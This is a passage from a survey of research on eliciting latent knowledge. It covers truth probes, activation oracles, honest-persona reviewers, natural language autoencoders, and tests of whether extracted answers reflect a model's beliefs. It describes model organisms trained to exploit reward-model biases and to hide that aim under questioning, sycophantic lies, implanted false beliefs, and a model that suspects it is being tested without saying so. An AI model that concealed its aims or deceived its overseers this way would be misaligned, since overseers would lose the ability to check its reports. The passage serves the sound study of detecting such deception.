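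Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained with correct labels. Looking for evidence of tampering worked best on the stories, though it fell far short of such a probe, and it also improved results on the rewritten texts. Some other methods ranked fake positives above real ones on the stories. No technique beat the simplest baselines on the programs that might be wrong, where the model was already poor at predicting test results.

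Roger and colleagues suspect that tampering is easier to detect than other hidden facts because failed attempts at tampering leave evidence. Their two less successful datasets contain no strong evidence of this kind. A bias that all radiologists share may not leave such evidence either, since they agree with one another on the scans they misread.

### Transfer to other topics, wordings and models

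A probe is useful for ELK only if it works on questions unlike those in its training set. By 2025 the evidence that probes can do this had become mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that more capable models represent truth along a more consistent direction, and that simple supervised probes can find this direction where it exists. These probes generalised well to logically transformed statements and to question answering.

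Small changes in wording can still reverse a probe's output. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on versions with "not". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, where they labeled true statements false and false ones true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

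*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether successful transfer could come from wording alone. It trains a classifier on short runs of words from the same statements, with no access to a language model, and compares it with published results for probes on two Llama 2 models:

| Training statements → test statements | Words only | Probe, 13 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
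| Number comparisons → Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Wording can't explain the success on translations, which is good evidence that the probe found something more abstract. In the second row, the same two numbers in the same order make one statement true and the other false, so a classifier that has learned which numbers tend to come first gets every answer wrong. The smaller model's probe did almost as badly. The larger model's probe no longer labeled most statements backwards, but its accuracy was still close to chance.

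The training set also matters. The probes in the first row learned from both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, which stopped them from relying on the order of the numbers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of topics on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they almost entirely failed on answers that the model had changed to please a user, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

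To collect those answers, the researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a biography of a user who had relevant expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and the answer that user believed. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. This is close to the problem of biased experts, because the model gives up its own answer for one from an apparent authority.

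A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain, and that a probe trained on a narrow set of data may find a mixture of them. A general direction can therefore exist even when developers lack the examples they need to find it. To detect sycophantic lies reliably, they would need labelled examples of such lies.

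Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make this harder. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one of 0.62 in the chat version. The difference appeared in smaller models too.

Later work hasn't removed these weaknesses. In tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes often fail when a prompt gives the model a persona that denies facts, and that they pick up accidental patterns in their training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) lists earlier findings that probes transfer poorly between datasets and are sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. It also notes that some probes may respond to the length of an answer. Training on several datasets at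 once has improved transfer, which fits the results of Ying and colleagues.

### Truth, common belief and what a speaker believes

A probe that transfers better could still be detecting a common opinion about what is true instead of the truth. Developers could be more confident in a probe if networks represented the two separately, and there is some evidence that networks represent different speakers' beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on Mistral-7B, a small language model, to detect both what a given character believes and what is actually true. A model with both representations could in principle output that the radiologists believe a patient is healthy while internally representing the patient as ill.

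Mallen and colleagues considered three ways a model might store Alice's and Bob's views. It might represent each person's view only when that person's name appears, represent both views all the time, or keep one central view and adjust it at the end to suit the context. The first would be bad for ELK because the truth would be missing whenever the model imitated Bob. However, probes could still find the right answers in Bob's contexts, which is evidence against this possibility. The third would help only if the central view were the true one rather than just the most common.

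Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated truth from a speaker's beliefs more carefully. They had models play historical figures and wrote two sets of false statements for each figure. The first set contained statements the person would have believed, such as the view of Darwin's contemporaries that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The second contained statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a probe that detects only truth should score both sets low.

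A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 identify as the character every time. Fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character also worked, but moved the falsehoods the character believes only 0.05 towards truth, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model mostly changed what it said rather than how it represented the facts. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a direction separating the two sets of falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, as one would expect if the model stored "people of that era believed this" separately from "this is true".

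The separation wasn't complete. The believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after the fine-tuning, so they must already have scored well above the average falsehood before it. The truth probe may partly detect how widely people have believed a statement, or falsehoods that people once found convincing may resemble true statements in other ways. With prompting or this kind of fine-tuning, playing any of the 15 characters also lowered the scores of the believed falsehoods less than those of the rejected ones.

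Other kinds of training had larger effects. A longer procedure that trains a model on a character's values and self-descriptions moved the believed falsehoods by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations too. It had the most effect on statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

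*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that presented a falsehood as fact. Afterwards, truth probes classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) likewise suggests that probes may detect what a model itself believes, which can differ from the correct answer, and found that their readings help predict whether a model will retract a mistake. That would suit ELK, which asks for the model's own view. But the false documents also made the falsehood a common claim in the model's training data, so the first result is equally compatible with a probe that detects what sources usually say. (Whether either representation deserves to be called a belief is a separate question.)

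The historical experiment has a related limitation. Modern texts say plainly that the aether doesn't exist, so a model could store "modern experts accept this" as its central view and "people in 1882 accepted this" as another. The experiment couldn't distinguish a probe for the first from a probe for truth. Most tests of truth probes have the same problem, because researchers take the correct answers from what experts now know. Telling the two apart would require both a model that had learned from something other than expert opinion and, as with the Scientist AI, a set of verified answers to questions that experts get wrong.

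## Getting a model to state its knowledge in words

A probe answers one question, chosen in advance, with a number, but a doctor who wants to know why the hospital's network predicts that a patient will get worse needs an answer in words. Producing one takes a much larger reporter than a probe, often a whole language model, which can easily represent how people reason. Anyone using such a method therefore needs a reason to expect that its answers reflect what the network knows rather than predict what a person would say.

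### Labels that predict one another

Developers usually turn a pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant by fine-tuning it on human judgments. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues replaced those judgments with labels that the model generates itself. This keeps labellers' mistakes out of the new training data, but the model has already learned a lot about people's mistakes from its pretraining text.

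Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum over examples of log P(label | example, all other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to a label given the other labelled examples in its prompt, and α is the weight on this term. The sum is high when all the labels follow one concept the model has learned. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true.

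Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The contradiction rule requires one "true" and one "false" in each pair. Of the remaining labellings, the one that best fits the model's understanding of "harmless" marks the second and fourth claims true. The words in the prompt therefore help determine which label means "true", a question that contrast-consistent search leaves open.

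Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the current ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

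The search can revisit examples to correct early mistakes. It took an average of two to four steps per label. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels and tested it on new examples.

| Task | ICM | Comparison labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
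| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

The third row provides little evidence about latent knowledge. The answer key was a majority vote of four people, so a model that predicted popular opinion perfectly would have scored 100%.

A fourth task comes closer to ELK. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to choose the one by the man. The correct answers came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five annotators labelled 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs, and were right on 53.8% and 60% respectively. ICM reached 80% on the full test set, about the same as training on correct labels. The annotators' 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, too small to explain the difference. A model that imitated these annotators would have scored about 60%, so ICM recovered something the annotators didn't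 know.

The author's gender also helps predict what a blog post will say next, and many bloggers mention it, so a language model is likely to represent it prominently. Wen and colleagues designed another task to show what happens when a concept is not prominent. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and asked the model which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. No method could have succeeded from that prompt, because it contained no hint of this preference.

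Biased experts create a different problem, because the question can fit both the concept we want and the one we don't. Suppose the hospital's network, given all the other labels, assigns 99% probability to each radiologist's reading and 97% to each patient's true condition. Over 1,000 scans, the predictability term before multiplying by α is about −10 for the readings and −30 for the true conditions. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the readings score higher. ICM favours the concept that the model can predict most easily, and for a model trained mostly on what people write, that could well be expert opinion.

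The researchers also used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus assigned the scores, so the comparison shows that the method works at commercial scale, but not that the assistant revealed facts people lacked.

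### Three challenges and two hopes

Canavan and colleagues argued that success on standard benchmarks could make unsupervised methods look safer than they are. They didn't test ICM. Their closest substitute was bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM while using much less compute.

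The first challenge was a distracting feature more prominent than truth, and it did the most harm when the feature was another person's opinion. On maths problems, a character's approval lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. Bootstrapped prompting was among the methods that sorted political claims by leaning instead of factual correctness. It did better on comments from news sites, where most other methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

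The second challenge was imbalance. Most code that a company checks is harmless, just as most of the hospital's patients don't have the atypical disease. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe sequences of computer commands, no method that used them achieved an AUROC over 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. Because it didn't use those examples, a probe trained on easy labelled questions reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, though it reached only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. On maths, training only on right solutions harmed the unsupervised probes, but training only on wrong ones had little effect.

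The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political value judgments that have no objective answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was about as confident on the value judgments as on the maths, even when it scored the maths accurately. An overseer therefore couldn't tell from an answer's confidence whether the model knew anything about the question.

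Two approaches might still have worked. One was to use unlabelled hard questions to find the concepts most prominent in the model, and labelled easy questions to rule out the wrong ones. The other was to use a group of predictors, since one might track truth even if the most prominent concept didn't. On political claims, only groups of probes built from principal components gave answers that followed factual correctness more than political leaning, but neither approach worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

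### Asking for an ideal evaluator's verdict

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the flawed feedback but tells the model how flawed it is. In its first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers to political prompts from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these answers, with a description of the perspective in each prompt. At test time, the prompt instead described an unbiased evaluator, which the model had never seen in training.

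On 1,350 new pairs of opposing prompts, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for models trained without descriptions and 49.4% for models trained with randomly shuffled ones. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, so accurate descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data. Another Claude model graded the answers, and the paper acknowledges that it might favour writing that resembles its own.

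The second experiment is the arithmetic test in which training partly rewarded a model for accepting a user's wrong sum. The description gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, between 33% and 100% in training and 0% in the final test. Average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without descriptions and 48.4% with shuffled ones. However, the researchers chose which saved version of each model to keep by testing it at 17%, outside the training range. Developers could not run such a test if they wanted answers about facts that nobody could check.

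A model trained this way is explicitly an evaluation simulator, but developers can change the evaluator it simulates. Such a model could still give honest answers. If the evaluator knows everything, the best prediction of its verdict on a scan is whatever is most likely according to the network's world model, so imitating the evaluator gives the same answer as reporting the model's own view.

The model might not take the description literally. It might instead use each description as a clue to which real people or programs supplied the feedback, and then interpret "ideal evaluator" as the best evaluator it has encountered. The paper responds that a model uncertain about its evaluator has reason to use the description as information in its own right, but the researchers remain unsure and think the problem deserves more attention.

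Suppose the hospital describes each reading as the work of a trainee, an experienced radiologist or a panel of three, then asks the network for the verdict of a reader who never makes mistakes. The more expert readers miss fewer ordinary tumours, but all three kinds call the atypical pattern healthy, so a network that extends the trend would do the same. The hospital could add readings corrected from patients' later records and label them as corrected. The training data would then include at least one evaluator without the bias, much as Lang and Forré's learner needed one vulnerability that the code reviewer noticed. Both experiments had this kind of variation. The political answers leaned in opposite directions, and accepting a wrong sum sometimes earned less reward than rejecting it and sometimes more.

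### Models that read another model's activations

Instead of changing what a model answers, developers can give its activations to a second model and question that one. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models for this purpose. The user runs the original model, called the target, on some text and records its activations at one layer. The user then writes a question for the oracle that includes a placeholder for each recorded list of numbers. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each list v to the oracle's own activations h at the matching placeholder:

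h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean a list's length as a vector, so the formula scales the added activations to the same overall size as those already there. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, others were yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and the rest were requests for up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. They then applied the oracles, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of the target. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. For models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

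An oracle used as a reporter has the original ELK problem. It learns from questions whose answers people know, and it is large enough to contain a human simulator. It could reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as a reader of that text would, which researchers call text inversion. An oracle for the hospital's network might reconstruct the scan and give the radiologists' reading.

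Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training target models on facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. They recorded activations from a sentence that gave only the person's name and asked the oracle about the rest. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, while one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Text inversion can't explain this, because the text didn't contain the facts. But most answers were wrong, and the oracles often guessed because their training hadn't taught them to express uncertainty. (The targets may not have stored the facts robustly either: they answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.)

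*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating these models. Its method improves the training conversations, uses activations from several layers, and trains on text the target model produced. According to the paper, the largest further gains will likely come from a better training task that needs no labels.

### An honest persona inside the same model

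In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a model to review its own answers. The reviewer, which they call an honest persona, is a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that developers can turn on and off. The model first answers with the adapter off. The program then turns the adapter on and adds a marker and a short instruction to review the answer for some kind of misbehaviour. The persona writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail", and the program removes the review before the conversation continues. Training the persona can't change the model's ordinary answers, because the adapter is off when the model writes them.

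Dietz and colleagues designed their training data to avoid training a human simulator. They reasoned that if someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the persona would most easily learn to imitate that outside reviewer. They therefore ran each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault, for example by telling the model not to upset an essay's writer when assessing the essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both versions when it wrote the reviews. The final dataset had 28,321 examples on 11 topics, from several models.

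Knowing both sets of instructions helps a reviewer recognise flattery, but not a tumour that every radiologist misses. A persona trained on the reviews could also still learn to predict what the reviewer would write.

The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to exploit, and deny exploiting, invented biases in its reward model, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations. Half the answers in the test showed one of these biases.

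| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's summary compares the persona's 96% with an earlier result near 0%, but the two figures use different measures. Averaged over both kinds of answer, the model without the persona scored 50%, and an outside reviewer that knew nothing of the invented biases scored 72%. The persona still did much better than the reviewer. It often named the bias it had followed, and sometimes mentioned a fictional Oxford study connected with the biases. In an empty conversation, it described habits such as asking German speakers for tips, which no outsider could have inferred.

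In the best version, the adapter was on while the model reread the conversation, so the persona worked from activations slightly different from those that produced the original answer. Versions that used the original activations averaged only 84.8% and 87.3%. The best version's result is therefore good evidence that the persona can report what the model has learned, but weaker evidence that it reads the computation that produced a given answer.

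In another experiment, the researchers estimated how much a persona relies on outside cues by pairing answers with the wrong instructions and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell by 9.2 percentage points for a persona reviewing answers from its own model, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on a different model's answers. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to the persona's knowledge of its own reasoning. The two conditions used different data, so the split is rough, but it suggests that a persona partly simulates an outside reviewer.

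On topics absent from training, personas were right 90.6% of the time and linear probes 81.0%. But personas detected invented statistics very poorly unless they had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. A network that maps the atypical pattern straight to "healthy" might likewise not represent that answer as false, so it could not report the mistake.

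### Translating activations without labelled answers

Supervised training for oracles works only where researchers already know what some activations encode. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with two models. A verbaliser turns a list of activations h into a description z, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

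loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter explanation for general readers, gives the reason for this design. Nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly, but researchers can test whether the description contains enough information for a second model to reconstruct the activation.

This rewards a verbaliser for describing more than human opinion. If the hospital's network represents both the tumour and the radiologists' reading, a description that mentions only the reading leaves out information needed to reconstruct the activation. The reward for mentioning the tumour depends on how much of the activation it accounts for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, so a rare or faint feature could be in the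 part that isn't recovered.

The loss also doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. A reporter could hide information in false statements that nobody can check, which is the counterexample the Alignment Research Center gave to similar contest entries. Anthropic's researchers discourage private codes by first training both models on Claude's summaries of text, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Training on the summaries alone recovers 30% to 40% of the variation, about half of the final figure, by describing the text as a reader might.

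Descriptions from the finished systems contain false statements. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers found that these errors usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. Naming the wrong king from the dynasty may help the reconstructor nearly as much as an accurate description would, which is a mild form of what the contest's counterexample predicted.

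The tools have nevertheless led to discoveries that people could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English questions. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated English questions with untranslated replies. In another case, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the difference into activations and added them to the model. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

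A model's beliefs are harder to confirm because there is no direct record of them. The verbaliser's descriptions sometimes indicated that Claude suspected a test but hadn't mentioned it. The researchers checked this indirectly and found that these signs were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. But a verbaliser that only detected how artificial a text looked would produce the same pattern.

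Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the company's interpretability team shifting from seeking a complete account of how networks work to research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

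A monitor can be useful even if it misses many problems and raises some false alarms, because people can investigate each alarm. ELK requires more, because the hospital would have to be able to trust a description that doesn't mention a tumour. A system that recovers only part of the activations can't yet justify that trust.

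## Checking whether an extracted answer is the model's belief

Suppose the hospital uses a probe, an activation oracle or an honest persona to extract the answer "no tumour" from its network. If a biopsy can show whether there is a tumour, the hospital can score the answer, but then it could have relied on the biopsy. The method matters most for patients whose diagnosis nobody can check, and the hospital has no known result to compare with the extracted answer in those cases.

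A direct translator and a good human simulator get the same score on every question that people can answer correctly. They may disagree on other questions, and when they do, people who score the answers by their own judgment will prefer the human simulator's. A hospital with both reporters would at least see that they disagree about a scan, but with only one it would notice nothing unusual.

Evidence about belief therefore has to come from something other than the score. It also has to keep three questions apart:

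- Is the answer true?
- Does the network represent it?
- Does the network use that representation to produce its outputs?

An honest reporter gives the answer that the network represents and uses, even if that answer is false. For example, a network that mistakes a tumour for scar tissue may represent "no tumour" and base its forecast on that. A large probe may give true answers that the network doesn't represent, because the early layers still contain most of the scan and the probe can learn to find tumours itself. And a network trained only on radiologists' readings might represent the outline of a hidden tumour but never use it, since the tumour doesn't affect the reading.

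### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief. The last column below shows how they apply to a representation of what radiologists think, which is the alternative a developer most needs to rule out.

| Standard | Requirement | Test | Would the radiologists' opinion pass? |
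|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right where the model should know the answer | Score a probe against known answers | Yes, on 950 of 1,000 scans |
| Coherence | Consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations | Compare the probe's outputs with one another | Yes, if radiologists are consistent |
| Uniformity | Readable in the same way across subjects | Train a probe on some subjects and test it on others | Yes, if the network represents expert opinion in general |
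| Use | The model relies on it to produce its outputs | Change the activations and observe the outputs | It depends on the output |

Developers can test a probe for accuracy, coherence and uniformity just by running it on more statements. To test whether the model uses the information a probe detects, they have to intervene on the activations, because some of that information may play no part in the model's computation.

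Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. This limits the test to settled claims, so it can't include whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. They list acceptance by the scientific community among the many other properties that coincide with truth on such claims. A human simulator trained on expert reports would track something very similar.

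Checking for coherence doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't give a high probability to both "even" and "odd". The check can therefore reveal a bad probe even on questions nobody can answer. It can't confirm that a probe has found the model's beliefs, because the probe could be tracking many other things that are also coherent, such as what most people in the West believe.

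To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change the activations that supposedly represent "Paris is in France" as true so that they represent it as false, then check whether the model still judges the sentence correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein also imagine a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model recommends the newspaper after an intervention makes it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it was probably using that representation. In general, though, researchers would need to know how a model combines its beliefs with its aims. More accurate beliefs would help both a model that informs people and one that deceives them, but would have opposite effects on what they write. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that comprehensive tests of use don't exist yet.

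The hospital is in a better position than most to check this, because its network produces both forecasts and readings. Suppose a developer has found a direction that might represent either the tumour or the radiologists' opinion, and pushes the activations towards "tumour". If the direction represents the tumour, the patient's forecast should get worse. If it represents the opinion, the predicted reading should change but the forecast should stay the same or improve, since doctors treat the tumours that radiologists find. The result would be harder to interpret if the direction mixed the two, or if the push produced activations that no real scan produces.

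### Interpretations that make the experts right

A logician could object that developers can always find a way to read a network that makes the experts' answers true. In logic, an interpretation assigns meanings to the words in a set of sentences. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation.

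For example, suppose that each of the hospital's 1,000 scans puts the network into a different internal state. A developer could define "tumour" as being in any of the states produced by the scans that radiologists labelled "tumour". All 1,000 labels, including the 50 mistakes, would then be true reports of the network's state. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such definitions, one for each way of labelling the scans. A reporter that used one of them would translate the network's state consistently, but its answer "tumour" would no longer mean that the patient has a tumour.

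Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar result for tests of use. These tests often ask whether a network carries out some simpler algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. An alignment map tells them which part of the state corresponds to which variable in the algorithm. With no limit on the map's complexity, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. (One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, as in the example of the scans.)

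The effect also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues took untrained language models with random parameters and trained flexible maps to match them to an algorithm that works out who receives something in a sentence with two names. Under these maps, the models behaved as the algorithm predicted in 100% of the interventions, even though they couldn't do the task.

One reply is to accept only simple interpretations, which would rule out the list of states because it takes many bits to write down and gives no answer for the next scan. Sutter and colleagues also note that the problem doesn't arise if the maps must be linear, as they are in most interpretability research. But evidence is growing that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A strict limit could also exclude the honest translation,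 which was very long in the Game of Life, and leave "what a radiologist would say" as the simplest remaining meaning of "tumour".

In their experiments, the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as language models trained. Researchers could therefore measure how much simpler a map is for a trained network than for a random one, which would be more informative than showing that a map exists.

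A second reply is that "tumour" should refer to whatever plays the causal role of a tumour in the network's computation. Given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, this helps only if we also limit the map from the network's internal states to concepts.

Predicting new behaviour is a stronger test. A developer fixes the meaning of "tumour", then uses it to predict outputs that were not used to choose that meaning, such as the network's forecasts for new patients. This fits the informal test of Christiano and colleagues, in which a model knows a fact if tracking it improves the model's predictions. However, a human simulator's meaning of "tumour" also predicts some new behaviour, such as the network's predictions of radiologists' readings. The test therefore has to use outputs that depend on the disease rather than on anyone's opinion of it.

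The history of a representation may also help show what it represents. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from them. Researchers could record when a representation first appears in training and which data produced it. The hospital trained its network on patients' later records before showing it any readings. If the network formed a representation of hidden tumours in that period, that representation is unlikely to represent what radiologists think, unless their opinions also shaped the records.

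### Test models with planted knowledge

Researchers can plant answers in a model so that they have known answers to check the extracted ones against. Quirky models have planted errors, and tests of Activation Oracles and Split Personality Training used planted facts and biases. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents a more difficult test model, which conceals its planted aim.

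They first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents describing 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited some of those biases. The model also exploited the biases left out of this second step, which suggests that it had learned a general aim. Finally, they generated many attempts to get the model to reveal this aim and trained it to resist them.

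Before this last stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to explain what it was doing. Afterwards, the interrogator almost never succeeded, even when it was given the secret or could write the start of the model's reply. Asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" or to write the user's next message also stopped working. But one feature of the model's activations still responded when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding an unnecessary decimal place. The feature also responded to the documents about the biases.

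This is good evidence that questioning can fail while the activations still contain relevant information, but weaker evidence that an auditor could have found the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they examined the 20 most active features, and in the original model this feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. They did not run a test with uninformed auditors and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped.

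Planted knowledge has other limits as a test of ELK. People can plant only facts they understand, so these models can't test whether a method works on concepts people lack. Planting also tends to leave many explicit statements of the fact in the training data, but a network might learn to detect hidden tumours from records that don't describe them. A method can also succeed by detecting side effects of the planting.

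### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

*Believe It or Not* addresses part of this problem by testing whether implanted facts behave like ordinary knowledge. It measures "belief depth" by whether a model applies the fact in related tasks, maintains it under challenge, and has activations for it that resemble those for true statements. These measures roughly correspond to use, coherence under pressure, and the accuracy of a truth probe, though the test of use examines behaviour without altering the activations.

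The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They compared three ways of implanting them: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, a direct edit of the model's parameters, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the falsehood as true. To test the cake fact, they asked the models to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another model argue against the falsehood for four turns.

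| Method | Applies the falsehood in related tasks | Maintains it under challenge | Standard truth probe classifies it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Editing parameters | Rarely | No | Less often |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The synthetic documents were less effective for blatant falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

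A developer who relies only on a truth probe could mistake a role the model is playing for its belief. A standard truth probe classified falsehoods introduced by prompting as true, yet the model often abandoned them when challenged. The probe may have detected what counted as true in that conversation, which the model would also track if it were only playing a role.

In a stricter test, researchers checked whether any linear probe could separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using these 40 topics and 20 they hadn't changed, they trained probes on 59 topics to classify statements on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but failed on every one about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

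*Believe It or Not* cautions that a model may represent a falsehood differently from ordinary facts and still believe it. Part of the successful probe responded to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The probe might therefore have detected the documents' style.

A deeply held belief can still be false. If every textbook repeats the radiologists' mistake, a language model trained on those textbooks could apply it in related tasks, defend it when challenged and represent it like any other fact. The model would then believe the mistake, and a perfect reporter would repeat it.

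### The model and the character it plays

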